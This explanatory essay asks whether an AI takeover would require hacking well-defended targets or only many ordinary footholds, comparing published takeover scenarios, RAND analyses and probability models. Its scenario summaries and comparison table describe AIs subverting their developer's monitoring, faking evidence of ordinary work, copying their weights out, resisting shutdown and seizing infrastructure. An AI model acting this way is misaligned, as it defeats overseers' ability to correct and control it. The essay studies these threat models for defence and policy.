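# Would an AI takeover need specific hardened targets, or would any large enough set of footholds do?

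## What is the dispute about?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system gains power over human affairs that people cannot take back. Researchers usually discuss it together with misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers never intended. In many of their scenarios, the AI starts by hacking into computers, which it then uses to acquire money, machines or weapons. Writers disagree about which computers it would need. Some think it would need a few well-defended targets, such as the largest clusters of AI chips, the systems that run clouds and power grids, and military networks. Others think that enough ordinary machines would do, or that the AI could go around the defended ones. A government that accepts the first view can concentrate on guarding a short list of targets. On the second view, neglected office servers and home routers are also part of the danger,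 and there are far too many to guard one by one.

The question reached the newspapers in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Numa Dhamani, who leads machine learning at the security firm iVerify, replied that the more useful question is what "take over" means operationally, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Much of the literature is also unclear on this point. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, found a notable lack of step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its present abilities to a catastrophe. Without such accounts, it is hard to tell whether two writers disagree about computer security or are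 picturing different events.

### The terms

The most important part of the definition of *takeover* is "cannot take back". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, surveyed definitions of the related term "loss of control" and found no agreed one. Some definitions, such as the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, leave open that people might regain control. Others, including the one in the International AI Safety Report, imply that there is no clear way to regain it. The survey sorts events by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop, and it reserves its top category for permanent outcomes such as human extinction. A takeover must also be permanent, but it need not cause extinction. An AI that shuts people out of their systems has not taken over if they can still force it out.

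A *foothold* is unauthorised access to one computer, account or device, whatever its importance, such as access to one person's email through a stolen password. The word comes from computer security. MITRE's *Initial Access*, an entry in a standard catalogue of attackers' behaviour, notes that some footholds allow continued access while others stop working once the owner changes a password. A *hardened target* is a system whose owner defends it by separating it from other networks, monitoring it closely and requiring human checks on important actions. A bank vault is protected in similar ways, since it stands apart from the public hall, has a camera on its door and opens only when two employees each turn a key.

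A *decisive asset* is something without which a particular plan fails. The key is decisive for a thief who plans to drive a car away, but not for one who plans to winch it onto a truck. A *sufficient set* is any collection of assets that together would be enough to achieve the goal. To steal the car, the key and some petrol would be a sufficient set, and so would the truck and an empty street.

A thief with the key also has *control* of the car, meaning the ability to use it. A vandal who slashes the tyres has only *denial*, the ability to stop others from using it. Denial is often much easier, and it can happen by accident. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm left airlines unable to use their computers, without giving anyone else control of them. Ortutay (2026) recalls in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that the update grounded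 flights and disrupted hospitals.

*Breadth* means attacking very many systems at once with modest effort on each, while *depth* means sustained, skilled effort against one defended system. Economists of computer crime drew this distinction long before anyone applied it to AI. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly changes with the number of victims from attacks that take separate effort for each. The first kind reaches orders of magnitude more people, so an attacker who puts effort into individual victims has to pick unusually valuable ones. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

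### The hardened-target argument

With these terms, the case for the first view fits into four lines:

1. Takeover requires certain decisive assets.
2. Those assets are hardened targets.
3. Breadth reaches only weakly defended systems.
4. So breadth alone cannot produce a takeover.

Few authors state the dispute this directly. Steckler (2026), a former company commander in the US Army, gives the clearest recent version of the military part in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*. Steckler writes that military equipment is generally physically secured, operated by people and not connected to the internet, so a swarm of AI agents with total control of the internet and the power grid could still disable almost none of the equipment in Steckler's old unit.

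The conclusion needs all three premises. If (1) fails, it doesn't matter how well the decisive assets are defended, because an AI may be able to take over without them. If only (2) fails, a mass campaign might pick up the decisive assets along with everything else. If only (3) fails, a mass campaign may reach those assets however well they are defended. Because (4) includes the word "alone", the argument leaves open that an AI could win through depth, by breaking into the defended systems one at a time.

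Premise (1) can be read in two ways. It could mean that each takeover plan has its own decisive assets, which is trivially true because every plan needs something. It could also mean that the same few assets are decisive in every plan, which is a more interesting claim, but the argument can work without it. Breadth could produce a takeover only if some set of weakly defended systems were sufficient for one. To rule this out, a defender of the argument has to show that every sufficient set includes at least one hardened system, though it can be a different system in each set.

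Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI would have to meet every requirement on a list or could choose among several routes. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND lists what an AI would need in order to exterminate humanity, including control of key physical systems and the ability to carry on without people, and concludes that an AI lacking any item would fail. If so, guarding one item well enough would stop the whole plan. (Vermeer's subject is extinction, which is much harder to bring about than takeover.) Steckler argues similarly that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but that a takeover has to get past all of them, so the improbabilities compound. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, describes alternatives instead. The AIs might recruit people, threaten leaders, deceive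 the company that runs them or mix these methods, and Karnofsky warns against counting on any particular way of stopping them. Both accounts can be accurate, since a plan can have several necessary steps and several ways of taking each. The odds then depend on how many of the alternatives are independent of the defended systems, a factual question that neither account settles.

### Where the argument can fail

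A critic can deny (1) in two ways. The first is to argue that many different sets would suffice, including some that contain nothing hardened. The second is to argue that the AI could get what a decisive asset provides without touching the asset. Karnofsky's AIs, for instance, need computers that nobody will switch off, and they get them without a break-in by persuading human allies to rent servers and buy property. Steckler, though sceptical, lists a similar route for military force, in which an AI might threaten or cajole leaders into ordering their troops to stand down. Isolating the hardened equipment from the internet would not stop such an AI.

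The objection to (2) is that some decisive assets are poorly defended. Ortutay notes that a company like Google can shore up its systems against AI attackers, while schools, hospitals and water treatment works can take years to patch software and build defences. This gap alone weakens the argument less than it might seem, because a badly defended waterworks helps a takeover only as part of a plan in which everything else the AI needs is also badly defended or open to it by other means.

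Premise (3) faces two challenges. The first is that attackers may reach defended systems through ordinary ones. Organisations with good security still buy software from suppliers, employ people with home computers and trust outside contractors. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have global impact. The 2024 outage gives this some support, since one supplier's mistake spread to airlines, financial companies and government offices. But the outage was an accident that disabled systems without giving anyone control of them, and it is weak evidence about systems kept off outside networks altogether. The second challenge is that (3) rests partly on the cost of studying each victim, which a mass attacker in 2011 could not afford. If AI makes skilled work cheap enough, an attacker may be able to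 target many victims and still study each one.

The other challenge is that the AI may already have access. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, argues on Planned Obsolescence that armed forces and police will increasingly need AI to protect them from other people's AI, until every military depends on it completely. A misaligned AI in that position would have authorized access, as an employee does. (3) would still be true, since breadth would still reach only weak systems, but it would no longer matter, because the AI would not need breadth to get in. Steckler thinks the US military is unlikely to hand over that much to AI, given how slowly it replaces even obsolete equipment. So the two disagree mainly about how institutions will behave, and very little about how well anyone can defend a network.

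### Four needs of a lasting takeover

A lasting AI takeover would require at least four things: somewhere for the AI to run, protection from shutdown, hard power or a substitute for it, and physical upkeep. The hardened-target argument may be right about one of these and wrong about another. But because a lasting takeover needs all of them, the argument holds if even one requires hardened assets.

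An AI can do nothing unless a computer runs it. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that a traditional botnet, a large group of hacked devices under one operator's command, costs its operator little to keep going, whereas a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power, which puts it on "a clear leash". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the current smart models need massive data centres just to run and that very few places could host them. If this is right and stays right, an AI would have to break into hardened targets to have somewhere to run, unless it could rent access to them. It would not need them for that purpose if capable models could run on ordinary machines.

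Breadth, by contrast, seems most useful for protection from shutdown. Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that people who recognised the threat could attack or switch off the few areas where most of the servers stand, so his AIs must find what the essay calls a headquarters. Large sites are the easiest places to run a large model, but also the easiest to find. Scattered footholds are worse places to run one, but they can't all be shut down from a single point. Anthropic has warned of rogue-AI botnets with "no centralised point to shut off", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), which also quotes an expert who detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Whether breadth would be enough depends on how fast people could clean the machines.

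Hard power is the ability to compel by physical force. An AI without it could do great harm and still lose, because soldiers and police could walk into buildings and cut cables. Steckler sees three ways for an AI to get hard power or neutralise it: seize existing weapons, build new ones, or get armed forces not to fight. For the third, it might be enough to deny armed forces the use of their equipment, for example by keeping every helicopter on the ground, without being able to control it. But Steckler's claim about the unit's equipment covers denial as well as control, so if it holds for armed forces in general, hacked civilian computers contribute little here except leverage over people.

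The remaining issue is upkeep, since chips fail, power stations need fuel and repair, and copper has to be mined. Denial does not help here, because an AI that shut down the grid would cut off its own electricity. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI could manage all of this upkeep without human labour. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years and puts the median at fifty years, partly because much of the knowledge that keeps a chip factory running is known to its staff but not written down.

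Extinction would require an AI to be fully independent of people, but a takeover might not. An AI in power might keep people working by paying or forcing them. Lee can imagine a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's directions, a decade or more before robots could replace them. But Lee thinks this would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough, alongside millions of robots. In either case, upkeep would depend more on whether people kept working for the AI than on which computers it had broken into.

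## Which assets do takeover scenarios require?

If every set of footholds sufficient for a takeover includes a hardened system, then takeover stories worked out step by step should have the AI break into one. Of the ten stories compared below, which are detailed enough to check, only one has the AI rely on hacking power grids or armed forces. Several others depend on a hardened system, but it is the AI company's own data centre, where the AI already works.

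### Stories that begin inside a company

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model, Agent-4, which also handles the company's cybersecurity. Staff find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, but an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 wins the trust of American officials, who fear falling behind China and put it into the armed forces. It also directs workers building factories in special economic zones, and by the end of 2028 the factories make a million robots a month. In 2029 Agent-5 makes a secret bargain with the leading Chinese AI, and in 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

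By then the AI has most of what a defender would want to guard, including the largest computing clusters and the newest weapons, but people handed these over. The takeover in the story depends on their permission, especially early on. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup in late 2027, but it holds back because people might still shut it down. In the story's other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

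*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, written with the team behind AI 2027, explores what Agent-4 might do if it saw its shutdown coming. Agent-4 could copy its weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) to outside computers, but it treats that as a last resort because it would have little computing power, no alibi if caught and no powerful allies. Instead, since it helps run OpenBrain's security, it lets Chinese hackers steal it. It then joins forces with the AI at China's leading company, and sends copies to cryptocurrency-mining farms and regional clouds only when that company is about to freeze it. So in this scenario, a hardened cluster with a friendly insider is much more valuable to Agent-4 than a scattered set of ordinary machines.

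A similar insider appears in *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, one of four stories summarised in Alvin Ånestrand's *What if Agent-4 breaks out*. An AI called U3 defeats its developer's oversight, and some copies escape unnoticed while others stay and keep improving. U3 stirs up conflict between the United States and China, then releases engineered pathogens in 30 major cities. It has already vaccinated criminal groups and cults, which help it rebuild industry faster than the other survivors can. U3 hopes for a full nuclear war, but its plan works without one, so nuclear weapons are useful to it but not decisive.

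In another story, the AI does not need to escape. The story is one of four short scenarios about GPT2030++, a hypothetical model that is superhuman at programming, hacking and persuasion and about as good as a person at planning. Companies under heavy competition let their AIs make business decisions, and one company's AI decides to eliminate every rival. It sells hundreds of millions of cheap household robots, each with a hidden weapon, until they outnumber the American and Chinese armed forces by more than ten to one.

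Holden Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes offers a set of options rather than a single story, but the steps have a clear order. The AIs first need the headquarters described earlier, a property where people will not switch them off. One option is to stay on the company's servers and fake the evidence of ordinary work, which makes the company's server farm the headquarters. From there they earn money, recruit people, and build factories and weapons. Eventually the headquarters is dangerous enough that governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Hard power comes late in this plan, and the AIs could build it, borrow it from a friendly government, or already be operating it.

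Karnofsky's confidence rests mostly on how many copies of an AI could run at once. On the essay's assumptions, the computing power that trained the first human-level AI could also run several hundred million copies of it for a year, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. Large computing clusters are therefore very important to the plan, but the AI would have little need to break into them, because the company would be running the copies itself.

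### Stories that begin on the open internet

Another of the GPT2030++ scenarios comes closest to an AI hacking its way to power. A user leaves the model collecting facts about physics for several weeks, and it develops an overriding drive to acquire information. The largest data centres are too well guarded, so to get more computers it takes over smaller ones or many personal machines, enough to run thousands of copies. The author considered having it capture its own data centre, which would have allowed millions of copies, but judged that the safeguards there would make this hard to do unnoticed.

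The AI then moves from spreading widely to attacking more critical systems. After adding surveillance cameras and messaging servers to what it controls, it realises that people will try to shut it down, and disrupts power grids, communication networks and defence systems to stop them. It might go on to seize civilian drones, and later military drones and missiles. Even then, the author is not sure that humanity would lose.

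A third GPT2030++ scenario stays with breadth throughout. A government builds an AI cyberweapon that copies itself onto the machines it attacks, and some copies lose the restriction that kept them to their target. They spread to a large share of the world's computers and phones and reinfect whatever people rebuild, until people are permanently locked out of digital devices. This would be a catastrophe, and an irreversible one, but it is denial without control. The AI wants only to copy itself, and it ends up governing nothing. (The remaining GPT2030++ scenario is about human terrorists who use AI to make a pathogen, so it is not a takeover by an AI.)

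Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* gives the fullest account of what a scattered population of AIs might do. It modifies the AI 2027 scenario so that rogue deployments, which are copies of an AI running without the oversight their developer intended, spread from mid-2026. There are about 100,000 copies by November 2026 and about a million by April 2027. Of the November copies, 70 per cent just earn money and spend much of it on renting more computing power. Only 3 per cent have destructive goals. Those copies attack power grids, ports and waterworks, but they hack about as well as human professionals, and most of the attacks fail. They do better against less well-defended targets that human attackers usually leave alone, such as disaster relief operations.

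Governments in this timeline cannot remove all the copies without closing most data centres, which would cost too much. Being spread widely therefore protects the copies from shutdown, as critics of the hardened-target argument would expect, but gives them very little power over anyone. This changes only when Agent-4, a far more capable model, escapes in late 2027. According to a reader's comment on *A possible future decentralized AGI proliferation*, Agent-4 takes over the other rogues and gets itself included in the superintelligence that ends up in charge. The timeline ends with two blocs of countries negotiating coexistence under that system, so Agent-4 gets its share of power through a settlement between states.

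The other stories in Ånestrand's comparison differ mainly in how strong the escaped AI is. In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, an AI called Clippy compromises a billion ordinary devices and trains itself to become much more intelligent. Governments try to lock down the internet, but the lockdown mostly stops law-abiding companies. Clippy then wins with self-replicating nanomachines. In *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, an AI called ALICE escapes from Google DeepMind in full view, attacks public infrastructure, and calls the US president with demands. In *AI and Leviathan*, weaker AIs infect computers around the world, and governments respond by nationalising computing and telecommunications. These rogue AIs are one cause of upheaval among many and never come close to taking over, so that story is not in the table.

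### The stories compared

| Scenario | Where the AI runs | How it avoids shutdown | Source of hard power | Hardened systems it must break into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, main ending | Its developer's data centres | Officials trust it and fear China | Robots and weapons built with state approval; pathogens | None from outside; it subverts its developer's monitoring |
| *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* | OpenBrain, then a Chinese rival, then small clouds | An allied AI; copies in several countries | A share in a treaty AI with a robot police force | None from outside; it helps others to steal it |
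| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* (U3) | Its developer's servers and the internet | Nobody notices the escape | Pathogens and human followers | Its developer's oversight, from inside |
| GPT2030++, business competition | Companies that use it | It persuades owners and the public | Household robots with hidden weapons | None |
| Cold Takes | Company servers, then a headquarters | Human owners, faked work, later deterrence | Several options, including building weapons | None in most versions |
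| GPT2030++, information gathering | Small data centres or personal machines | It disrupts grids, networks and defences | Hacked drones, perhaps missiles | Grids, communications, defence systems |
| GPT2030++, runaway cyberweapon | A large share of all devices | It reinfects whatever people rebuild | None | None named |
| Rogue Replication Timeline | Rented clouds | Too many copies to remove | A share in the ruling AI, by settlement | None; most attacks on infrastructure fail |
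| *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* (Clippy) | A billion ordinary devices | Lockdown of the internet fails | Nanomachines | None |
| *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* (ALICE) | The internet | Threats and attacks | None yet; it makes demands | Some public infrastructure |

Only the information-gathering scenario depends on hacking a grid or a military. In seven others, the AI gets hard power by building weapons, letting people build them for it, or bargaining for a share of power. In the last two, the AI does not get hard power, although ALICE attacks infrastructure to pressure the government. Karnofsky also allows for hacking into weapons as one of several possibilities.

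The ten stories aren't independent of each other, since two are variants of AI 2027, three come from a single author, and Ånestrand took inspiration from the U3, ALICE and Clippy stories when writing the timeline. Authors also choose plots for their own reasons. The count is therefore evidence of what people who have thought through a takeover find believable, but it can't establish what would work. Still, these authors could have had their AIs hack a military, and most chose something else. The GPT2030++ author ranks the business and cyberweapon scenarios as more plausible than the one with the hacked grids.

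The stories give no more support to the view that enough ordinary footholds would do. Three of them rely mainly on copies spread across very many ordinary machines or accounts. In one, the result is permanent denial, and in another, the copies survive without much influence until a far stronger AI arrives. In the third, Clippy controls a billion ordinary devices but has no army, so its win depends on nanomachines that nobody knows how to build.

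Takeover scenarios most often require the data centre of a leading AI company. AI 2027, its variant about competing AIs, the U3 story and Karnofsky's version with the faked work all need one. All four resemble the route through the AI company that Ajeya Cotra has described, in which the AI starts on the inside. The data centre may be decisive for these plans, and it may be very well defended against outsiders, but the AI has to defeat the people and programs that watch it from within. A defender who thinks only about intruders would miss that threat.

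### Lists of what an AI would need

Analysts have also tried to state the requirements directly. In 2025 a team at RAND set out to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team examined nuclear war, pathogens, and gases that heat the planet, and found four capabilities that an AI would need in all three cases. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) gives the list:

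1. the aim of wiping out humanity;
2. a working connection to important cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical equipment;
3. a way to keep running once nobody is left to maintain it;
4. enough skill at persuasion or deception to get people's help and stay hidden.

Only (2) concerns anything an AI could hack, and hacking is not the only way to meet it. For nuclear weapons, perhaps the most closely guarded assets, The Sociable reports that RAND considered three routes. A government might deliberately give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make them, or an AI might take control without authorisation. Only the third requires a break-in. An air gap would not prevent the first, and it would help against the second only if the false information had to cross it.

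Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The team could not rule out extinction by pathogens. It judged that the heating gases could make the planet uninhabitable, but it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in this. These results don't transfer directly to takeover, because an AI able to launch a tenth of those warheads would not need to kill everyone if governments obeyed its threats.

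The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that RAND has the order wrong. An AI that had already gained control of society could cause extinction whenever it liked, for instance by ordering one part of the population to kill another, and it would have billions of years to do it. If so, (3) matters less at the start, because the AI could keep people as its maintainers until it had replacements. But this reply assumes the AI already has control, and the two views of hacking differ on how it would get it.

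Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get for itself, enough resources, permissions, capabilities and means of acting to cause a loss of control. They name no particular asset it would need. From there, a loss of control needs only a trigger, which could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. This is close to the idea that any large enough set of footholds would do, since the ingredients might come from many places. But Stix and colleagues do not say how much is enough. They also leave human disempowerment out of their scope because it is so uncertain, so their account cannot settle whether a takeover would need hardened systems. In their advice, they do single out critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes places to deploy an AI, but their concern there is what access people will grant it.

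Satellites allow a more concrete test, because they are poorly defended and much depends on them. One analysis assumes a superintelligent AI controls several hundred to several thousand commercial satellites but has no robots, agents or property on the ground. It excludes hardened military satellites, which look very robust. The AI could ground aircraft in some regions, disrupt phone networks and gather material for blackmail. But less than 5 per cent of the world's communications go by satellite, and most infrastructure that relies on satellites has backups that could take over within hours to weeks. A GPS outage would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, roughly a tenth of the daily cost of COVID-19. The analysis concludes that the AI could easily cause disruption and could coerce some people, but could control only limited areas for a limited time.

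This result counts against the idea that any large collection of footholds would be enough. Even thousands of satellites fall short because people on the ground have alternatives, though they rate highly in the analysis as a supplement to other methods. A brief loss of navigation might matter a great deal to an AI that already had an army, but much less to one that hoped the outage would make people surrender.

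### Are the stories too vague?

Like Chin, Dubber and Lazar (2025) complain about missing steps. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, they argue that AI safety researchers mostly show that catastrophe is conceivable, without specifying how a misaligned AI would turn its aims into large-scale damage. Their examples include arguments that a superintelligence would escape any containment, and the theory of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI replaces them. They describe a more specific danger that doesn't require superintelligence. States have reasons to build autonomous AI cyberweapons that target electricity, fuel and water, and might lose control of them.

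That does supply a mechanism for damage. But Dubber and Lazar define a catastrophe by the size of the losses, so a runaway weapon that blacked out a country would meet their definition without putting any AI in charge of it. They explain how a country could be denied the use of its infrastructure, but they leave the step from there to AI control as unexplained as it is in the work they criticise.

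The objection is also too broad for the stories in the table, which all have some sequence of steps. A reader of *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* raised a better version in the comments. Companies own the chips at the start and acquire more through investment, but by the end the AIs control the chips directly, and the reader asked what happens in between. Another reader answered that control changes hands once the AI's side has enough military power to stop anyone from taking the resources back. This seems right, and the difficulty is then explaining how the AI gets that power.

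Several stories give the least detail at that point. The GPT2030++ story covers the disruption of power grids, communication networks and defence systems in a single sentence. Karnofsky suggests on Cold Takes that AIs might infiltrate computers worldwide until they could disable or control most other people's equipment. That would be an enormous achievement, but he gives it only a clause. AI 2027 treats its robot build-up in far more detail, estimating how fast a robot economy could double and comparing the build-up with the conversion of car factories in the Second World War. The Clippy story is vague about its nanomachines, so the vagueness is not confined to hacking. But among these writers, those who describe an AI building an army explain more of how it would do so than those who describe an AI stealing one.

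Karnofsky calls the details of his takeover scenarios necessarily speculative and offers them as examples. His worry is that a huge population of skilled, cooperating AIs would be dangerous, much as people would have reason to worry if a population of similar size on another planet were attacking civilisation through the internet. The AI 2027 team compares its task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It still chose to be specific, because a story in which the AI won by some unspecified means would have lost much of its value.

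The chess comparison is fair in that a beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, but a beginner can still know that a grandmaster with only a king and a bishop left cannot force checkmate. The hardened-target argument is similarly about which assets an AI would need, so a critic can't refute it by pointing out that the AI would use its assets well.

GPT2030++, by contrast, says that none of the four scenarios is likely as written, because each is too specific. It puts the chance that something like each one is possible at between 3 and 20 per cent. Working out the details moderately lowered the author's estimate of the danger, because hacking and biological weapons both proved more difficult than expected. This is one person's experience, but it is a reason to be wary of any scenario that covers an AI's takeover of a military in a single sentence.

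## Why might the decisive targets be the ones that breadth cannot reach?

In takeover stories, the AI usually has some way around the best-defended systems, such as a trusted role inside the company that owns them. It would probably need one, because owners spend most on defending what matters most to them. A power company puts more effort into protecting its control room than its marketing department's laptops, because an intruder in the control room could do far more harm. If most owners do the same, the most important systems will tend to be the hardest to break into, and an attacker who takes whatever is easy will mostly get systems that their owners considered less important.

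Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a million computer systems and that 100 of them are decisive for some takeover plan. A broad campaign breaks into 30 per cent of the ordinary systems but only 0.1 per cent of the decisive ones. The attacker gains about 300,000 footholds, but there is a nine in ten chance that none of them is a decisive system. If the decisive systems were no harder to break into than the rest, the attacker could expect to hold about 30 of them. In both cases the AI would have hacked about 30 per cent of the country's computers, so the size of a campaign is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

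How closely a system's protection matches its importance depends partly on who bears the losses. A company protects a system according to what an intrusion would cost it. A small firm may maintain software that thousands of others use. If someone tampered with that software, the customers together would lose far more than the firm, but the firm has little reason to spend money on their behalf. Owners also prepare for the attackers they know, mainly thieves and spies. A warehouse of idle computers might be valuable to an AI that needed somewhere to run, but the warehouse's owner will guard it only as much as the threat from thieves and spies justifies.

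The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that spending on systems has kept up with their importance. According to NCSC's *Cyber chief*, buying "tech on the cheap" has left organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit longstanding weaknesses. NCSC also expects a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. The hardened-target argument is compatible with this divide if the decisive assets are all among the systems that keep pace. But NCSC sees a realistic possibility that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if their defences lag, which would put some of them in the more vulnerable group.

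### How defences take away the advantage of numbers

An attacker who goes after many targets can fail against almost all of them and still gain a great deal. The defences around a hardened target counter this strategy in different ways.

Separating a system from other networks leaves outside machines with no network route to it, or only a few guarded ones. If there is no route, a hundred thousand hacked home routers are no more useful than one. If a few connections remain, for example for software updates, the attacker can try only those, however many footholds it has, and the defender knows which ones to watch.

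Custom equipment makes each attack take more work. A power station may have equipment configured for that site alone, so an attacker has to study it separately and can't reuse most of what it learns. AI may be eroding this defence. Anthropic describes an exercise in which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had the company's AI, Claude, imitate attacks on a model water treatment plant. The laboratory estimated that Claude cut the time needed to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours. The researchers had supplied some ready-made tools, and reconstructing an attack is probably easier than inventing one, so the saving may be smaller against a real and unfamiliar plant. Even so, custom equipment is a poor defence against AI if it protects a site mainly by making attacks tedious.

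An attacker can fail repeatedly on unmonitored machines without consequence, but any failure on a monitored network may alert someone who then fixes the flaw, cuts the connection or warns other owners. Each further attempt makes this likelier, so making many attempts against such a network is not purely an advantage.

Human authorisation means that a person must approve important actions, such as disconnecting part of a grid or firing a missile. An attacker who controls the computer still needs that approval, and footholds elsewhere don't provide it. A hundred unusual requests in one morning would also look more suspicious than one. The weak point is the person's information, since an operator who sees false readings may approve the wrong action in good faith.

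A patient and skilled attacker may still get past all of these defences.

### Some invented probabilities

A few simple calculations show how much depends on the structure of the attacker's plan. The probabilities are made up for illustration and are not estimates of what an AI could do.

Suppose a plan requires capturing five targets, and the attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of capturing each. The chance of capturing all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Steckler's point that improbabilities compound relies on arithmetic like this.

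The chance of capturing all five targets is much higher if they can fail together. Suppose all five run the same software, and the 10 per cent is the chance that this software has a flaw the attacker can use. The flaw then opens either all five targets or none, so the chance of capturing them all is 10 per cent. That is 10,000 times higher than before, although each target on its own is just as hard to capture. Even a 1 per cent chance of a flaw common to all five would raise the original figure about a thousandfold. A long list of necessary assets is therefore reassuring only if the assets would fail for different reasons. Customers of the same cloud service, for example, may share its flaws.

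An attacker who needs only one success has much better odds. With twenty independent routes and a 5 per cent chance on each, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. This case is closer to how Karnofsky sees the problem, with AIs that can bribe, threaten, deceive or build their way to power.

A realistic plan would combine the two structures. If an AI has five needs and twenty such routes to each, its chance of meeting all five is 0.64⁵, or about 11 per cent. If one of the needs has only a single route, with a 10 per cent chance of success, the overall chance drops to 1.7 per cent. If defenders then cut the chance on that route to 1 per cent, the overall chance drops below 0.2 per cent, and it could not exceed 1 per cent even if the AI were certain to meet the other four needs.

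An attacker who relies on breadth makes many attempts that are each unlikely to succeed. A thousand independent attempts with a 0.1 per cent chance each will produce at least one success 63 per cent of the time. But suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that one common obstacle defeats every attempt, perhaps because all the targets confirm important commands by telephone. The chance of at least one success then falls to about 6 per cent. Even a million attempts would raise it only to 10 per cent, which is the chance that the obstacle is absent.

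Similarity between systems helps an attacker who needs all of them, because they may share flaws, but hurts an attacker who needs any one of them, because they may also share obstacles. Critics who worry about the flaws and sceptics who count on the obstacles can therefore be describing the same systems.

Alarms have much the same effect as a common obstacle. Go back to the thousand independent attempts, and suppose that each failure has a 1 per cent chance of alerting a defender who then shuts out the whole campaign. On any one attempt, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.001 and sets off the alarm with probability 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01. The alarm is about ten times as likely, so success comes first only about 9 per cent of the time:

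0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.00999) ≈ 0.09

Usually the campaign is over within the first 200 attempts, and the attacker never gets to use the other 800.

This last result assumes that one alarm protects every target. If the thousand targets belong to different owners who don't warn each other, an alarm protects only one of them, and the overall chance goes back to 63 per cent. The same is true if the attacker makes all thousand attempts within a few minutes, before anyone can react. Monitoring should therefore protect a military network under one command much better than a thousand separate waterworks, unless the waterworks share warnings very quickly.

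### Hubs and random failures

Network science offers a more mathematical version of the argument. In a 2000 study in *Nature*, the physicists Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási examined what happens to networks as they lose nodes, the points that the links connect. They removed nodes either at random, as when equipment breaks down, or starting with those that had the most links, as when an attacker targets the hubs. On a map of the internet, removing a random 2.5 per cent of the nodes made no difference to the average distance between the rest, while removing the 2.5 per cent with the most links more than tripled it.

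If hubs are the decisive assets, a broad campaign looks much like random failure. It may do even less damage, since hubs are probably better defended than other nodes and so would be compromised less often than chance would predict.

Reuven Cohen and colleagues worked out in the same year how many nodes a network can lose at random before it breaks into small pieces. For a network whose links are otherwise random, the share is

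1 − 1/(κ − 1),

where κ is the mean squared number of links per node divided by the mean number. The derivation is short. Imagine following a randomly chosen link to the node at its end. A node with ten links is ten times as likely to be there as a node with one link, and averaging with those weights gives a node with κ links. One of them is the link just followed, so κ − 1 lead onwards. If a share f of all nodes has failed at random, only (1 − f)(κ − 1) of the onward links still lead to a working node. As long as this number is above 1, each step opens up more than one further step on average, and a large part of the network stays connected. The network breaks up when the number falls to 1, and solving for f gives the formula.

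A network with randomly placed links and an average of four per node has κ = 5, so it breaks up only after losing 75 per cent of its nodes at random. Hubs raise this threshold. In an invented network with the same average, 98 per cent of the nodes have two links each and 2 per cent have 102 each. Its κ is 53, so random failures would have to remove 98 per cent of the nodes to break it up. But an attacker could do so by removing only the 2 per cent that are hubs. About half of all link ends belong to hubs, so without them each link between the remaining nodes leads on to only about half a further link on average, well below the one needed to hold the network together.

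This mathematics concerns denial, where a failed node is useless to everyone, so it leaves open what an attacker could do with nodes it controlled. It also applies to any network that an AI builds out of hacked machines. If such a network had a high κ, defenders cleaning machines at random would have to clean nearly all of them before the rest could no longer communicate with each other.

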